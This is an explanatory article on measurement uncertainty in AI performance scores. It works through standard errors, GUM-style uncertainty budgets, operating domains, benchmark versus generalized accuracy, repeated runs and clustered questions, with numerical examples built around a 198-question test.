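# Measurement Uncertainty in AI Performance: Influencing Factors and the Operating Domain

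## What a performance figure measures and what can be uncertain about it

A performance figure is the number an evaluator reports for an AI system's results on a test, such as the share of questions a language model answers correctly or the error rate of an image classifier. Developers use these figures to compare systems, and buyers and regulators use them to decide where a system may run. A different test, or the same test set up differently, would usually have produced a somewhat different number. The study of measurement uncertainty in AI performance covers how large these differences are, what causes them, and the range of inputs and conditions to which the figure applies.

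Take a language model that answers 80% of 198 test questions correctly (158 right answers, to the nearest whole question). The model is imaginary, but the test size is real. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has 198 questions, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes. The usual first step is to compute the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would show across many tests of the same size. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

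√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.0284, or 2.84 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points, from 74.4% to 85.6%. Greater precision requires many more questions, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Halving the interval takes 792 questions, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes more than 6,000.

Miller's interval assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If someone repeatedly drew 198 new questions from that population and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population. The ±5.6 points therefore cover only the chance variation in which questions landed in the test and in the model's answers on that one run. Random sampling is an idealisation for GPQA Diamond, whose compilers kept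 only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The population is then something like "all questions that would have survived the same filter", and no one has a list of those questions.

The interval does not include any other source of uncertainty. The formula has only two inputs, p and n, so it cannot reflect how the evaluator worded the prompt. If a second wording had produced 76% and a third 84%, the formula would have put an interval of roughly the same width around each. It also does not account for a scoring program that misreads some answers, users who phrase their questions less carefully than an examiner, or conditions the test never included, such as another language. A larger test would not reduce these effects. With 19,800 questions, the standard error would fall to 0.28 points, but a badly chosen prompt would have as large an effect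 as before.

### The basic terms

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a vocabulary for these problems, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains for several international bodies. The JCGM defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". In one of its examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the rod is at 23 °C when measured, its length differs from the measurand, and the result needs a correction.

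For an AI system, the measurand is the performance of a stated system on stated tasks under stated conditions. The phrase "80% accurate" leaves most of that unstated. It could refer to the 198 questions themselves, to graduate-level science questions in general, to such questions under any sensible prompt, or to whatever chemists type into the system at work. The same 158 right answers are evidence about all four, but the evidence gets weaker from the first to the last. The uncertainty also depends on which one is meant. For someone who cares only about those 198 questions, chance in selecting the questions doesn't matter and ±5.6 points is too wide, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). For someone who cares about the chemists' use at work, it is probably too narrow. An engineer can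 calculate the rod's length at 20 °C from its length at 23 °C, but evaluators have no comparable formula for turning an exam score into a score at the laboratory bench.

Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the evidence. When expressed as a standard deviation, it is called the standard uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty includes the effects of errors that repetition does not reveal and any vagueness in the definition of the measurand, according to the notes to JCGM's *measurement uncertainty* entry. The 2.84 points are therefore one component of the standard uncertainty of the 80% figure, and they are the whole of it only if every other component is negligible.

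Uncertainty about a performance figure depends on the evidence the evaluator has. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) stress that metrologists understand uncertainty as a description of what someone knows, not as a property of the thing being measured. Two evaluators can therefore attach different uncertainties to the same 80% figure without either being wrong, if one has tried ten prompts and the other only one.

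An influencing factor is a property of the input, the context of use or the test set-up that alters the measured performance when it changes. The nearest official term is "influence quantity". JCGM's *influence quantity* entry defines it narrowly, as something that affects the reading without affecting the quantity being measured. When someone measures a rod with a micrometer, for example, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity but the rod's temperature is not. The older, wider sense includes both and is still used in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the standard handbook on the subject.

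The wide sense suits AI better because the two kinds of disturbance are hard to separate. A script that misreads the model's answer letter resembles the warm micrometer. Blur in a photograph resembles the warm rod, since it can make an image classifier actually perform worse, not just appear to. Prompt wording can be either kind, depending on the measurand. It is part of the definition, as 20 °C is for the rod, if the claim concerns the model under one fixed prompt. But if the claim concerns the model's performance for people who phrase questions in their own way, the wording varies across the cases the claim covers, so its effect belongs in the uncertainty.

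An operating domain is the stated set of inputs and conditions in which a system should work and to which its claimed performance applies. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it an "operational design domain". The definition in the British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) allows for restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and for the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The operating domain sets how far influencing factors may vary while the claim still applies. Instrument makers have long set similar limits. According to the entry *influence quantity* (2001) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, assigning a result to a measurement requires knowing whether the relevant influence quantities lie within their specified range.

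Adel and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learned to recognise vessels from images taken in the Antarctic. It may not transfer to warm waters, where the types of ship, the light and the image quality all differ. Listing the permitted conditions is not enough, because performance also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose such a system identifies 90% of vessels correctly by day and 60% at night. A test with two daytime images for every night-time one gives 80%. On a ship that meets as many vessels at night as by day, the same system will identify 75% correctly, even though every image lies inside the operating domain.

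### The uncertainty of a prediction and the uncertainty of a score

Much of the literature on "uncertainty in AI" concerns how much confidence a model assigns, or should assign, to a single output, rather than the uncertainty of a performance figure. A classifier may attach a probability of 0.9 to the label "ship", and a model that estimates blood pressure from a pulse sensor may give a range with its estimate. Adel and colleagues, who work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), mostly discuss this kind of uncertainty. In one of their examples, a machine-learning model processes the readings of a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, to find the moment at which a small metal ingot inside it melts, and gives an uncertainty for that result. The model there is part of the measuring instrument, whereas in a performance evaluation the model is what is being measured and the test is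 the instrument.

The two uncertainties can vary independently. Suppose the model in the running example attaches 99% confidence to each of its 198 answers. It is badly overconfident, since a fifth of the answers are wrong, but the score is still 80% and the interval is still ±5.6 points because the formula uses only the right and wrong marks. If the model attached 80% confidence to each answer instead, its confidence would match its results almost exactly, but the interval would be the same. Even a very precise score does not help a user tell which answers are wrong.

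A model's average confidence could replace a test of its accuracy only if confidence and accuracy agree, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, warns that nothing guarantees this. A mismatch between the two is called miscalibration. Engineers can reduce it after training, for example by rescaling the model's probabilities, but the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for pulse-sensor data, notes that these methods need a separate set of cases for the adjustment. Engineers must then check whether the adjustment worked by again comparing the model's confidence with known answers on a finite set of cases. The result of that comparison is itself a performance figure with its own measurement uncertainty.

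### Random and systematic error

Error is the difference between a measured value and the value it should have had. JCGM divides it into random error, which changes unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and systematic error, which stays constant or changes predictably. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so a second run on the same 198 questions might give 156 or 161 right answers. That variation is random error, and averaging over more runs reduces it.

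A faulty answer key, by contrast, affects every run in the same way. Suppose the key is wrong on six questions and the model answered all six correctly. The real result is 164 out of 198, or 82.8%, and every rerun will understate it by the same three points. That is slightly more than one standard error, and repeating the test would not reveal it. An evaluator who finds the six questions can correct the score, but one who suspects faults in the key and cannot locate them can only widen the stated uncertainty, a practice that JCGM recognises. Few reports of benchmark scores could meet the GUM's starting assumption, quoted by Adel and colleagues, that the evaluator has searched thoroughly for systematic effects and has already corrected the result for every important one they found.

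Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what the evaluator repeats. Error from the choice of questions is random if the evaluator assembles a new test each time, but constant if they rerun the same 198 questions. A set that happens to be a little easy for the model will be a little easy on every run. Close agreement across a hundred reruns is therefore good evidence that the model is consistent, but almost no evidence that it would have scored 80% on another 198 questions.

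### An open problem

On 4 June 2025 Agnès Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, gave a talk entitled *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA* at a seminar on AI in mechanical engineering. The first half covered AI as a measurement tool, including the prediction uncertainty of models that read pulse signals, and the second half covered the measurement of AI itself. Delaborde went through the principles of metrology and raised open questions about most of them. For measurement uncertainty, she asked what the influencing factors are and what the AI's domain of operation is. She also reported a common view that current evaluation methods are empirical, subjective and prone to accumulating uncontrolled uncertainties.

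The American counterpart is broader. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists open questions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates leading AI models. One is how evaluators should "identify, quantify, and communicate sources of uncertainty in an evaluation setup". The paper adds that some published benchmark results still lack error bars. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a NIST request for public comment, says consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge".

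Standard errors answer part of the CAISI question, and software now makes them easy to produce. *evalci* (2026) presents a small free program that turns a table of marked answers into a confidence interval. Its premise is that evaluators kept treating scores as exact even though the statistics already existed. Delaborde's two questions are harder because a single table of right and wrong answers cannot show the effect of a factor that stayed fixed throughout the test, so evaluators have to vary that factor. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) takes a step in that direction by estimating how much a score changes across system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), instruction formats and text-generation settings when the budget for trials is small.

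Four groups of specialists approach the problem differently. Metrologists want a score to have an uncertainty budget, a table of the sources of uncertainty and their sizes, and NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* presents uncertainty as a field in which the national laboratories should lead. Statisticians, among them Miller and the statistical modellers at NIST, treat a score as an estimate from a sample, whose precision depends on the population of questions behind it and on how often the evaluator repeats the run. Certifiers such as TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), an inspection and certification company, want a statistical definition of the application domain and a minimum performance requirement, which the system must meet on independently sampled data. Validity critics doubt that the test measures the right thing, and Keller and colleagues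 give the standard example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems.

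## The metrologists' view that a score needs an uncertainty budget

National metrology institutes, such as NPL in Britain, LNE in France, PTB in Germany and NIST in the United States, maintain their countries' measurement standards. Metrologists consider a measurement incomplete without a stated uncertainty, as Adel and colleagues at NPL stress. If one model scores 80% and another 78%, a reader cannot tell whether the first is better without knowing how far off each score might be. For the same reason, a buyer who requires 75% cannot tell whether either model meets that requirement.

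Metrologists agreed on how to state uncertainty fairly recently. In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) consulted 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that had replied by early 1979 wanted one international procedure for stating uncertainty, but they did not agree on what it should be. A working group wrote a brief recommendation in 1980, and a later group expanded it into the GUM, published in 1995. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the 1995 text with minor corrections. AI evaluation today looks much like metrology before the GUM, with several methods in use and wide agreement that scores need some statement of uncertainty.

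A GUM uncertainty also carries over into later calculations. If a hospital estimates how many patients a screening program will miss each year, the standard uncertainty of the program's error rate becomes one input to the uncertainty of that estimate. If that standard uncertainty covered only the choice of test cases, the hospital's estimate would look more certain than it is. The institutes also don't sell AI models, and a post on the AI Standards Hub, a British site that NPL helps to run, presents this independence as a reason for them to act as neutral testers of AI.

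### The procedure

The evaluator first defines the measurand, in as much detail as the desired accuracy requires. The GUM's example is a steel bar about one metre long. Stating its length to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and air pressure at which the length applies, but stating it to the nearest millimetre does not. Likewise, an evaluator must specify which prompt wordings a score covers to report an accuracy of 80.2%, but not to report that the model is right about four times in five. For the running example, let the measurand be the model's accuracy on the population of questions that the 198 represent, averaged over all sensible wordings of the prompt, with no marking errors.

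Next comes a measurement model, an equation that gives the measurand Y in terms of input quantities X₁ to X_N. The inputs include the reading itself and every influence quantity or correction that could matter. For the score, a sum will do:

Y = observed score + correction for the prompt + correction for scoring mistakes

The best estimate of each correction is zero, because the evaluator has no evidence that this prompt or the scoring program raised the model's score. Each correction still has an uncertainty, so it belongs in the equation.

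Every input then needs a standard uncertainty. A *Type A* evaluation obtains it by statistical analysis of repeated observations. For n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their mean is s/√n. The 198 marks are such a series, and the standard uncertainty of their mean is the familiar 2.84 points.

A *Type B* evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or general experience. The evaluator expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution and takes its standard deviation. Suppose the evaluator used only one prompt but is practically sure, from experience with similar models, that this wording moved the score by no more than 3 points either way. With no reason to prefer any value between those limits, the GUM's choice is a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is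 the half-width divided by √3:

3 / √3 ≈ 1.73 points

Suppose hand checks of earlier tests suggest that scoring mistakes contribute a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point, or about two answers in 198. Both figures are illustrative.

The labels Type A and Type B refer only to how the evaluator obtained an uncertainty estimate, not to whether the error is random or systematic. If the evaluator had run ten prompts and analysed the spread, the prompt component would have been Type A, but not necessarily more reliable. A standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one estimated from fifty is still uncertain by 10%. The GUM therefore recognises that a Type B estimate can be as reliable as a Type A estimate from a small sample.

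Inputs differ in how strongly they affect the result, so the evaluator multiplies each input's standard uncertainty by a *sensitivity coefficient*, the change in Y per unit change in that input. The coefficient is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, but the evaluator can also find it by experiment, changing that input and holding the rest constant. In the sum above, every coefficient is 1. For the imaginary vessel-recognition system that is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, the coefficient for the share of night-time images is −0.3, because each extra percentage point of such images lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. If a ship's operator estimates the share of night-time encounters with a standard uncertainty of 10 percentage points, this contributes 3 points to the uncertainty of the system's accuracy on that ship.

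The evaluator then adds the squares of the weighted components and takes the square root, which gives the *combined standard uncertainty* u_c:

u_c² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + … + c_N²u_N²

This form assumes that the inputs are independent. If the errors in two inputs are correlated, the evaluator adds a covariance term, 2cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼr, where r is their correlation. The GUM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard and wired in series. The standard's uncertainty is 0.1 ohms. Treating the ten calibrations as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the chain, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. The same problem arises when one scoring program marks ten AI tests. If its mistakes shift every score by the same unknown amount, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point, averaging the ten scores leaves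 that uncertainty at 1 point, whereas independent shifts would reduce it to 0.32.

Finally, the evaluator multiplies u_c by a *coverage factor* k, usually between 2 and 3, to get an *expanded uncertainty*. When the combined distribution is close to normal and the components are estimated from enough data, k = 2 gives an interval that covers roughly 95% of the values reasonably attributed to the measurand.

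### The budget for the 80% score

| Source | Evidence | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sampling | 198 marked answers | A | 2.84 | 8.07 | 67% |
| Prompt wording | Within ±3 points, uniform | B | 1.73 | 3.00 | 25% |
| Scoring mistakes | Hand checks of earlier tests | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% |
| Combined | | | 3.47 | 12.07 | 100% |
| Expanded (k = 2) | | | 6.9 | | |

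The result is 80% ± 6.9 points, or 73.1% to 86.9%, compared with ±5.6 points for question sampling alone. The GUM uses "confidence interval" in its statistical sense, only for intervals whose uncertainty components all come from Type A evaluations, so the term does not apply here.

The table is mainly useful for deciding what to do next. Perfect scoring would narrow the interval only from ±6.9 to ±6.7, while a hundred times as many questions would narrow it to ±4.0, close to the minimum set by the prompt and scoring components. The independence of those two components is also worth checking, because a prompt that leads the model to format its answers oddly may cause the scoring program to misread more of them. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would widen the interval to ±7.4.

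A quarter of the total rests on the evaluator's opinion about prompts. The shape of the assumed distribution matters little, since a triangular one, which treats values near the limits as less likely, would give ±6.5. The limits matter more. Limits of ±1 point would give ±6.1, and limits of ±6 would give ±9.2. Under the GUM, evaluators still choose the limits, but they should list every component and document its source so that a reader who disagrees with ±3 can redo the calculation. The usual error bar omits the prompt's effect, which amounts to an unstated assumption that it is zero.

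Under the GUM, an evaluator who knows the size of an error, for example from finding six wrong entries in the answer key, should correct the score. Widening the interval instead is acceptable only in very special circumstances.

### Run-to-run noise

The table has no separate line for the model's randomness, although the score would change if the evaluator ran the 198 questions again. The model answered each question once, so the variation among the 198 marks already includes this randomness.

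Under the GUM, a separately evaluated component enters the budget only to the extent that its effect does not already show in the scatter of the observations. Suppose the model always gets 60% of the questions in the population right and gets each of the others right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%. The variance of a single mark is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from differences between questions and 0.10 from randomness in the model's answers. For 198 questions, the standard uncertainties from these two sources are 1.74 and 2.25 points, which combine to √(1.74² + 2.25²) = 2.84 points. An evaluator who measured the 2.25 points by rerunning the test and added them to the budget as a fourth line would count the same effect twice, and would report ±8.3 points instead of ±6.9.

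Prompt wording passes this test because the evaluator used one wording throughout. Any overall effect it had applied to all 198 questions, so it does not show up in the scatter among them. If the evaluator had drawn a wording at random for each question, the marks would already include the variation between wordings, and the evaluator would have to remove the 1.73 points from the budget. The interval would then be ±6.0, without any extra runs.

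### Repeatability, reproducibility and operating conditions

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), now in its corrected third edition (JCGM 2012), also defines terms for the conditions under which a measurement is repeated. *Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the procedure, operators, equipment, operating conditions and place stay the same and little time passes. For a language model, that means running the same version with the same prompt, settings and software on the same afternoon. *Reproducibility* is the agreement when places, operators and measuring systems differ, as when a second laboratory writes its own prompt and scoring program. *Intermediate precision* falls between the two and covers repetition in one place over a longer period, which would suit an online model that its supplier updates from time to time.

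In the coin-tossing example, the standard deviation between reruns of the same 198 questions is 2.25 points. The standard deviation between laboratories that use the same questions but choose their own prompts and scoring programs is √(2.25² + 1.73² + 1.0²), or about 3.0 points. An evaluator who reports "the standard deviation across runs" gives the 2.25 figure, which is too small for readers who want to know what another laboratory would find.

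The VIM also defines three kinds of operating condition, which limit how far influence quantities may vary. *Rated operating conditions* must hold for an instrument to perform as designed, and are the instrument maker's counterpart of an operating domain. According to the note in JCGM's online entry, they generally consist of intervals for both the measured quantity and the influence quantities. *Reference operating conditions* are those an evaluator prescribes for testing an instrument or comparing results. *Limiting operating conditions* are extremes that an instrument must withstand without later performing worse under its rated conditions.

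The International Electrotechnical Commission uses "reference condition" for the conditions in which an instrument's uncertainty is smallest. Benchmarks are close to reference conditions, with a fixed prompt, clean inputs and a known answer format. Instrument buyers know to look for the rated conditions too, but a buyer of an AI system often gets a score from near-reference conditions and has to guess how it carries over to rated conditions.

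*Definitional uncertainty* is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement can achieve. Suppose a supplier claims an accuracy for the vessel-recognition system without giving the share of night-time images. The accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and a uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Testing a million images would not reduce this uncertainty, but adding "with two daytime images for every night-time one" to the definition would remove it.

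### How far the analogy holds

The definition of "reasoning" is harder to complete. A steel bar has a length even if nobody has a good ruler, and people agree on what a longer bar would be, but it is unclear which tasks count as reasoning, how much each should weigh, and whether one number can describe the ability at all. The definitional uncertainty of "this model's reasoning ability" may be larger than everything else in the budget, and unlike with the ships, there is no obvious range from which to calculate it. The GUM's stated scope is a well-defined physical quantity with an essentially unique value.

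Reasoning also has no unit and no reference standard. In the VIM's example, the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because a chain of calibrations links both to the metre. Scores on two reasoning tests have no such common reference. A GPQA Diamond score can be traced only as far as the answer key, which depends on the judgement of the experts who wrote and checked it.

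Metrologists have some answers to this, because they already work with properties that have no unit. Rockwell hardness and the octane number of petrol are defined only by an agreed test procedure, and JCGM counts both as *ordinal quantities*, whose values can be ranked but whose differences have no physical meaning. A reasoning score could have the same status. It would then describe only how the model did on this procedure, and a rise from 50% to 54% need not represent the same gain in reasoning as a rise from 90% to 94%.

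The share of correct answers is a quantity, whether or not reasoning is one. It is a ratio of two counts, and both counts and ratios are quantities under the VIM, so the GUM's arithmetic applies to the score. That arithmetic does not justify inferring an ability from the score. The inference depends on how the measurand is defined, and the person making the claim has to defend it.

Where a measurand has no single value, the GUM also suggests reporting the set of quantities that describes how it varies. For the ships, that would mean reporting 90% by day and 60% at night and leaving each operator to work out an average. This seems to me the most useful of the replies for AI, although it only helps with factors the evaluator has thought of.

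Any uncertainty budget can omit an effect that nobody has recognised, even though the effect changes the result. Metrologists look for such effects by comparing results from different laboratories. Two results for the same measurand are *compatible*, in the VIM's sense, if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. For two laboratories that share the 198 questions and differ in everything else, that standard uncertainty is √2 × 3.0, or about 4.3 points. A 12-point difference between their scores would probably mean that at least one budget omitted an effect or that the supplier changed the model between the two tests. The comparison would not reveal errors in an answer key that both laboratories used.

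### Class labels

A more technical gap is that a GUM uncertainty describes a spread of numerical values, while classifiers output categories such as "tanker", "trawler" and "iceberg". The VIM calls such categories *nominal properties* and excludes them from measurement. It calls finding out which category applies "examination".

Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose a way to extend the GUM to cover them. In place of a best value and a standard deviation, the classifier gives a probability for each class, and a single statistic summarises how spread out the probabilities are. The statistic should be 0 when one class has all the probability and, after rescaling, 1 when all K classes are equally likely. The commonest choice is the entropy:

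H = −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

If a four-class classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to its top class and the other three classes share the rest equally, H is 0.68. If one other class has the remaining 0.3, H is 0.44, since two classes then have zero probability. Wilcox's variation ratio, a simpler statistic that uses only the top probability, is 0.40 in both cases. Later calculations can use the whole set of probabilities, much as they use a standard uncertainty under the GUM.

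Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in such a prediction: errors in the training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and errors in the new input. They apply the framework to classifying land cover from satellite measurements, using a fairly simple statistical model that represents four of the five sources explicitly. They also apply it to detecting an irregular heartbeat from wearable pulse sensors, using a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, which captures uncertainty from both the data and the model but does not separate the sources. An uncertainty budget is a table of uncertainties by source, so the framework comes closer to producing one with the simpler land-cover model.

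The proposal concerns single predictions and does not give the uncertainty of a test score. To score a test, an evaluator only needs to mark each label right or wrong and count, so the score is still an ordinary ratio.

The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* went to a vote from April to July 2026. It adds a chapter on nominal properties, including an entry for "examination uncertainty", but keeps the existing definition of measurement. One commenter wanted to drop the chapter and widen "quantity" to include categories, but JCGM refused because this "contradicts a century-long tradition". Bilson and colleagues report that metrologists are divided on this issue, and publications from NIST and New Zealand's national laboratory already use "measurement" for both quantities and categories.

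### Current programmes

The institutes do not claim that the GUM is enough by itself. Another post on the AI Standards Hub describes uncertainty budgets as their traditional contribution and says that AI also needs other approaches. Adel and colleagues point to a research agenda from the European Metrology Network for Mathematics and Statistics, in which NPL has a leading part. The agenda includes a standard interface for benchmarking, validating and certifying machine-learning models.

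The main international effort is at BIPM, whose Forum on Metrology and Digitalization is the context for its article on trustworthy data and AI, *Metrology in the Digital Age* (2025). The forum has a task group on safe and trustworthy AI. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI (FORUM-MD-TG-AI)* gives the group's terms of reference, which date from February 2025. They cover both how metrologists can use AI and how metrology can help those who assess AI. An earlier BIPM listing, under a slightly different name, shows a chair from NPL and members from NIST and several other national institutes. Martin Koval of the Czech Metrology Institute now chairs the group, which met four times between November 2025 and June 2026.

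Two of the group's eight tasks directly concern performance figures. One is to produce guidance on traceability, uncertainty and bias for machine-learning algorithms, which includes analysing the gaps in existing methods and consulting JCGM. The other is to examine the metrics and test methods that AI developers already use and how they relate to metrological ones. The group also has to write a common vocabulary that points out where the two fields use words differently. "Accuracy" would be a good word to start with, since in AI it means the percentage of correct answers, while the VIM defines it as a quality with no numerical value.

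## The statisticians' view that a score is a sample from a population of tasks

In AI evaluation, "accuracy" can refer to two quantities, and an evaluator has to choose one before calculating an interval. NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes them. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's expected accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The average score usually estimates both, so a results table rarely shows which one its author meant. The intervals differ because the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalized accuracy.

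To separate this luck from chance in the model's answers, statisticians give each question its own probability p of a correct answer. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes benchmarking in this way, with each question's p drawn from an unknown distribution of difficulty. The variance of p across questions is the *between-question variance*. The average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the marks on one question vary from run to run, is the *within-question variance*. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

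for generalized accuracy: (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n

for benchmark accuracy: (within-question variance / K) / n

Suppose the model in the running example always answers 68% of questions correctly, always fails 8%, and gets the other 24% right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, the between-question variance is 0.10 and the within-question variance is 0.06. For 198 questions, the 95% intervals are:

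| Runs of each question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.6 points | ±3.4 points |
| 10 | ±4.5 points | ±1.1 points |

Running each of these 198 questions ten times instead of once cuts the uncertainty about them by two-thirds, but it reduces the uncertainty about other questions only slightly. No number of runs would bring the generalized interval below ±4.4 points. If the evaluator had instead collected one answer to each of 1,980 different questions, the interval would be ±1.8 points.

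A single run cannot show the split between the two components. They were the other way round in the earlier coin-tossing example, yet one run of either model would give about 158 right marks and 40 wrong ones. One run is therefore enough to calculate the ±5.6 but not the ±3.4, which takes at least two runs to show how often the model gives different answers to the same question.

Repeated runs also make it easy to treat marks as independent when they are not. Doing so with the 1,980 marks from ten runs gives an interval of ±1.8 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a code-generation case in which Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems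 and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

### Which accuracy to report

The choice between the fixed benchmark and the population of tasks as the target depends on the decision the score will inform. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target when someone reports results on a published test, compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed collection such as an item bank, and prefers the population when the problems stand in for tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of AI 800-3, also leaves the choice to the evaluator, though it notes that evaluators often want to make statements about the population.

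The choice can change the conclusion. NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracies may differ significantly on GPQA Diamond while their generalized accuracies do not. Both results can be correct, because one model did better on those questions, but there are too few questions to show that it would do better on others.

It also changes the uncertainty budget. The metrologists' table lists 2.84 points for question sampling, which assumes that the measurand covers questions outside the test. If the measurand were benchmark accuracy, that figure would fall to 1.74 points, using the components above. The illustrative component for prompt wording, 1.73 points, would then be about as large, so the evaluator would have as much reason to try other prompts as to rerun the questions.

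With many runs per question, evaluators can also estimate more than the average, such as the share of problems that a model can solve at all. One success in ten attempts shows that the model can solve a problem, but ten failures are still compatible with a success probability as high as 26%. Ye shows that the counts give a useful lower bound on this share, while the upper bound stays near 100% whenever some problems remain unsolved. The same is true of the chance of success in far more attempts than the evaluator ran.

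### Reducing noise between runs

How many runs are worth doing depends on the between-question and within-question variance. Miller considers a case where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. Once the within-question variance divided by the number of runs is small relative to the between-question variance, more runs barely reduce the variance of the score.

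If a model answers with a single token (a word or word fragment) without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the model's probability for the correct token as the score for the question. This removes the within-question variance without running the question repeatedly. It doesn't work for models that write out their reasoning, because the answer then depends on text that differs from run to run.

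Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's text. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get every question with a probability above one half right and every other one wrong. The within-question variance drops to zero, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, exactly the sum of the two old components. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and further runs can no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, because it changes the configuration of the system being measured. If the probabilities had been spread evenly between one third and 1, the average would have risen from 67% to 75%.

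### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that a test's questions are drawn independently, but many are not. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about each passage, and multilingual tests often translate one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to fail all the questions on it, so ten questions about one passage contain less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

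Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. With s for the score on a question, s̄ for the overall average and c for the cluster (the passage, say), the squared standard error becomes:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of questions within a cluster. A pair adds to it when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the pairs' contributions cancel out and the result is the ordinary standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

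Miller tested Anthropic's models and found that the size of the correction varies a great deal. The standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, and rose by a tenth on RACE-H, a set of English exam questions with only three or four to a passage.

Survey statisticians summarise the precision lost to clustering as a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same cluster. The variance of the score is multiplied by this factor. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each school maths problem, all made from one template. Over repeated draws, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came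 from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The ordinary 95% interval did not widen with the clustering, and it contained the right value in only 51% of the ten-template draws.

Clustered methods have trouble in these cases because they estimate the differences between clusters from the clusters in the test. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which simulates new tests by resampling whole clusters. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, they contained it 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one.

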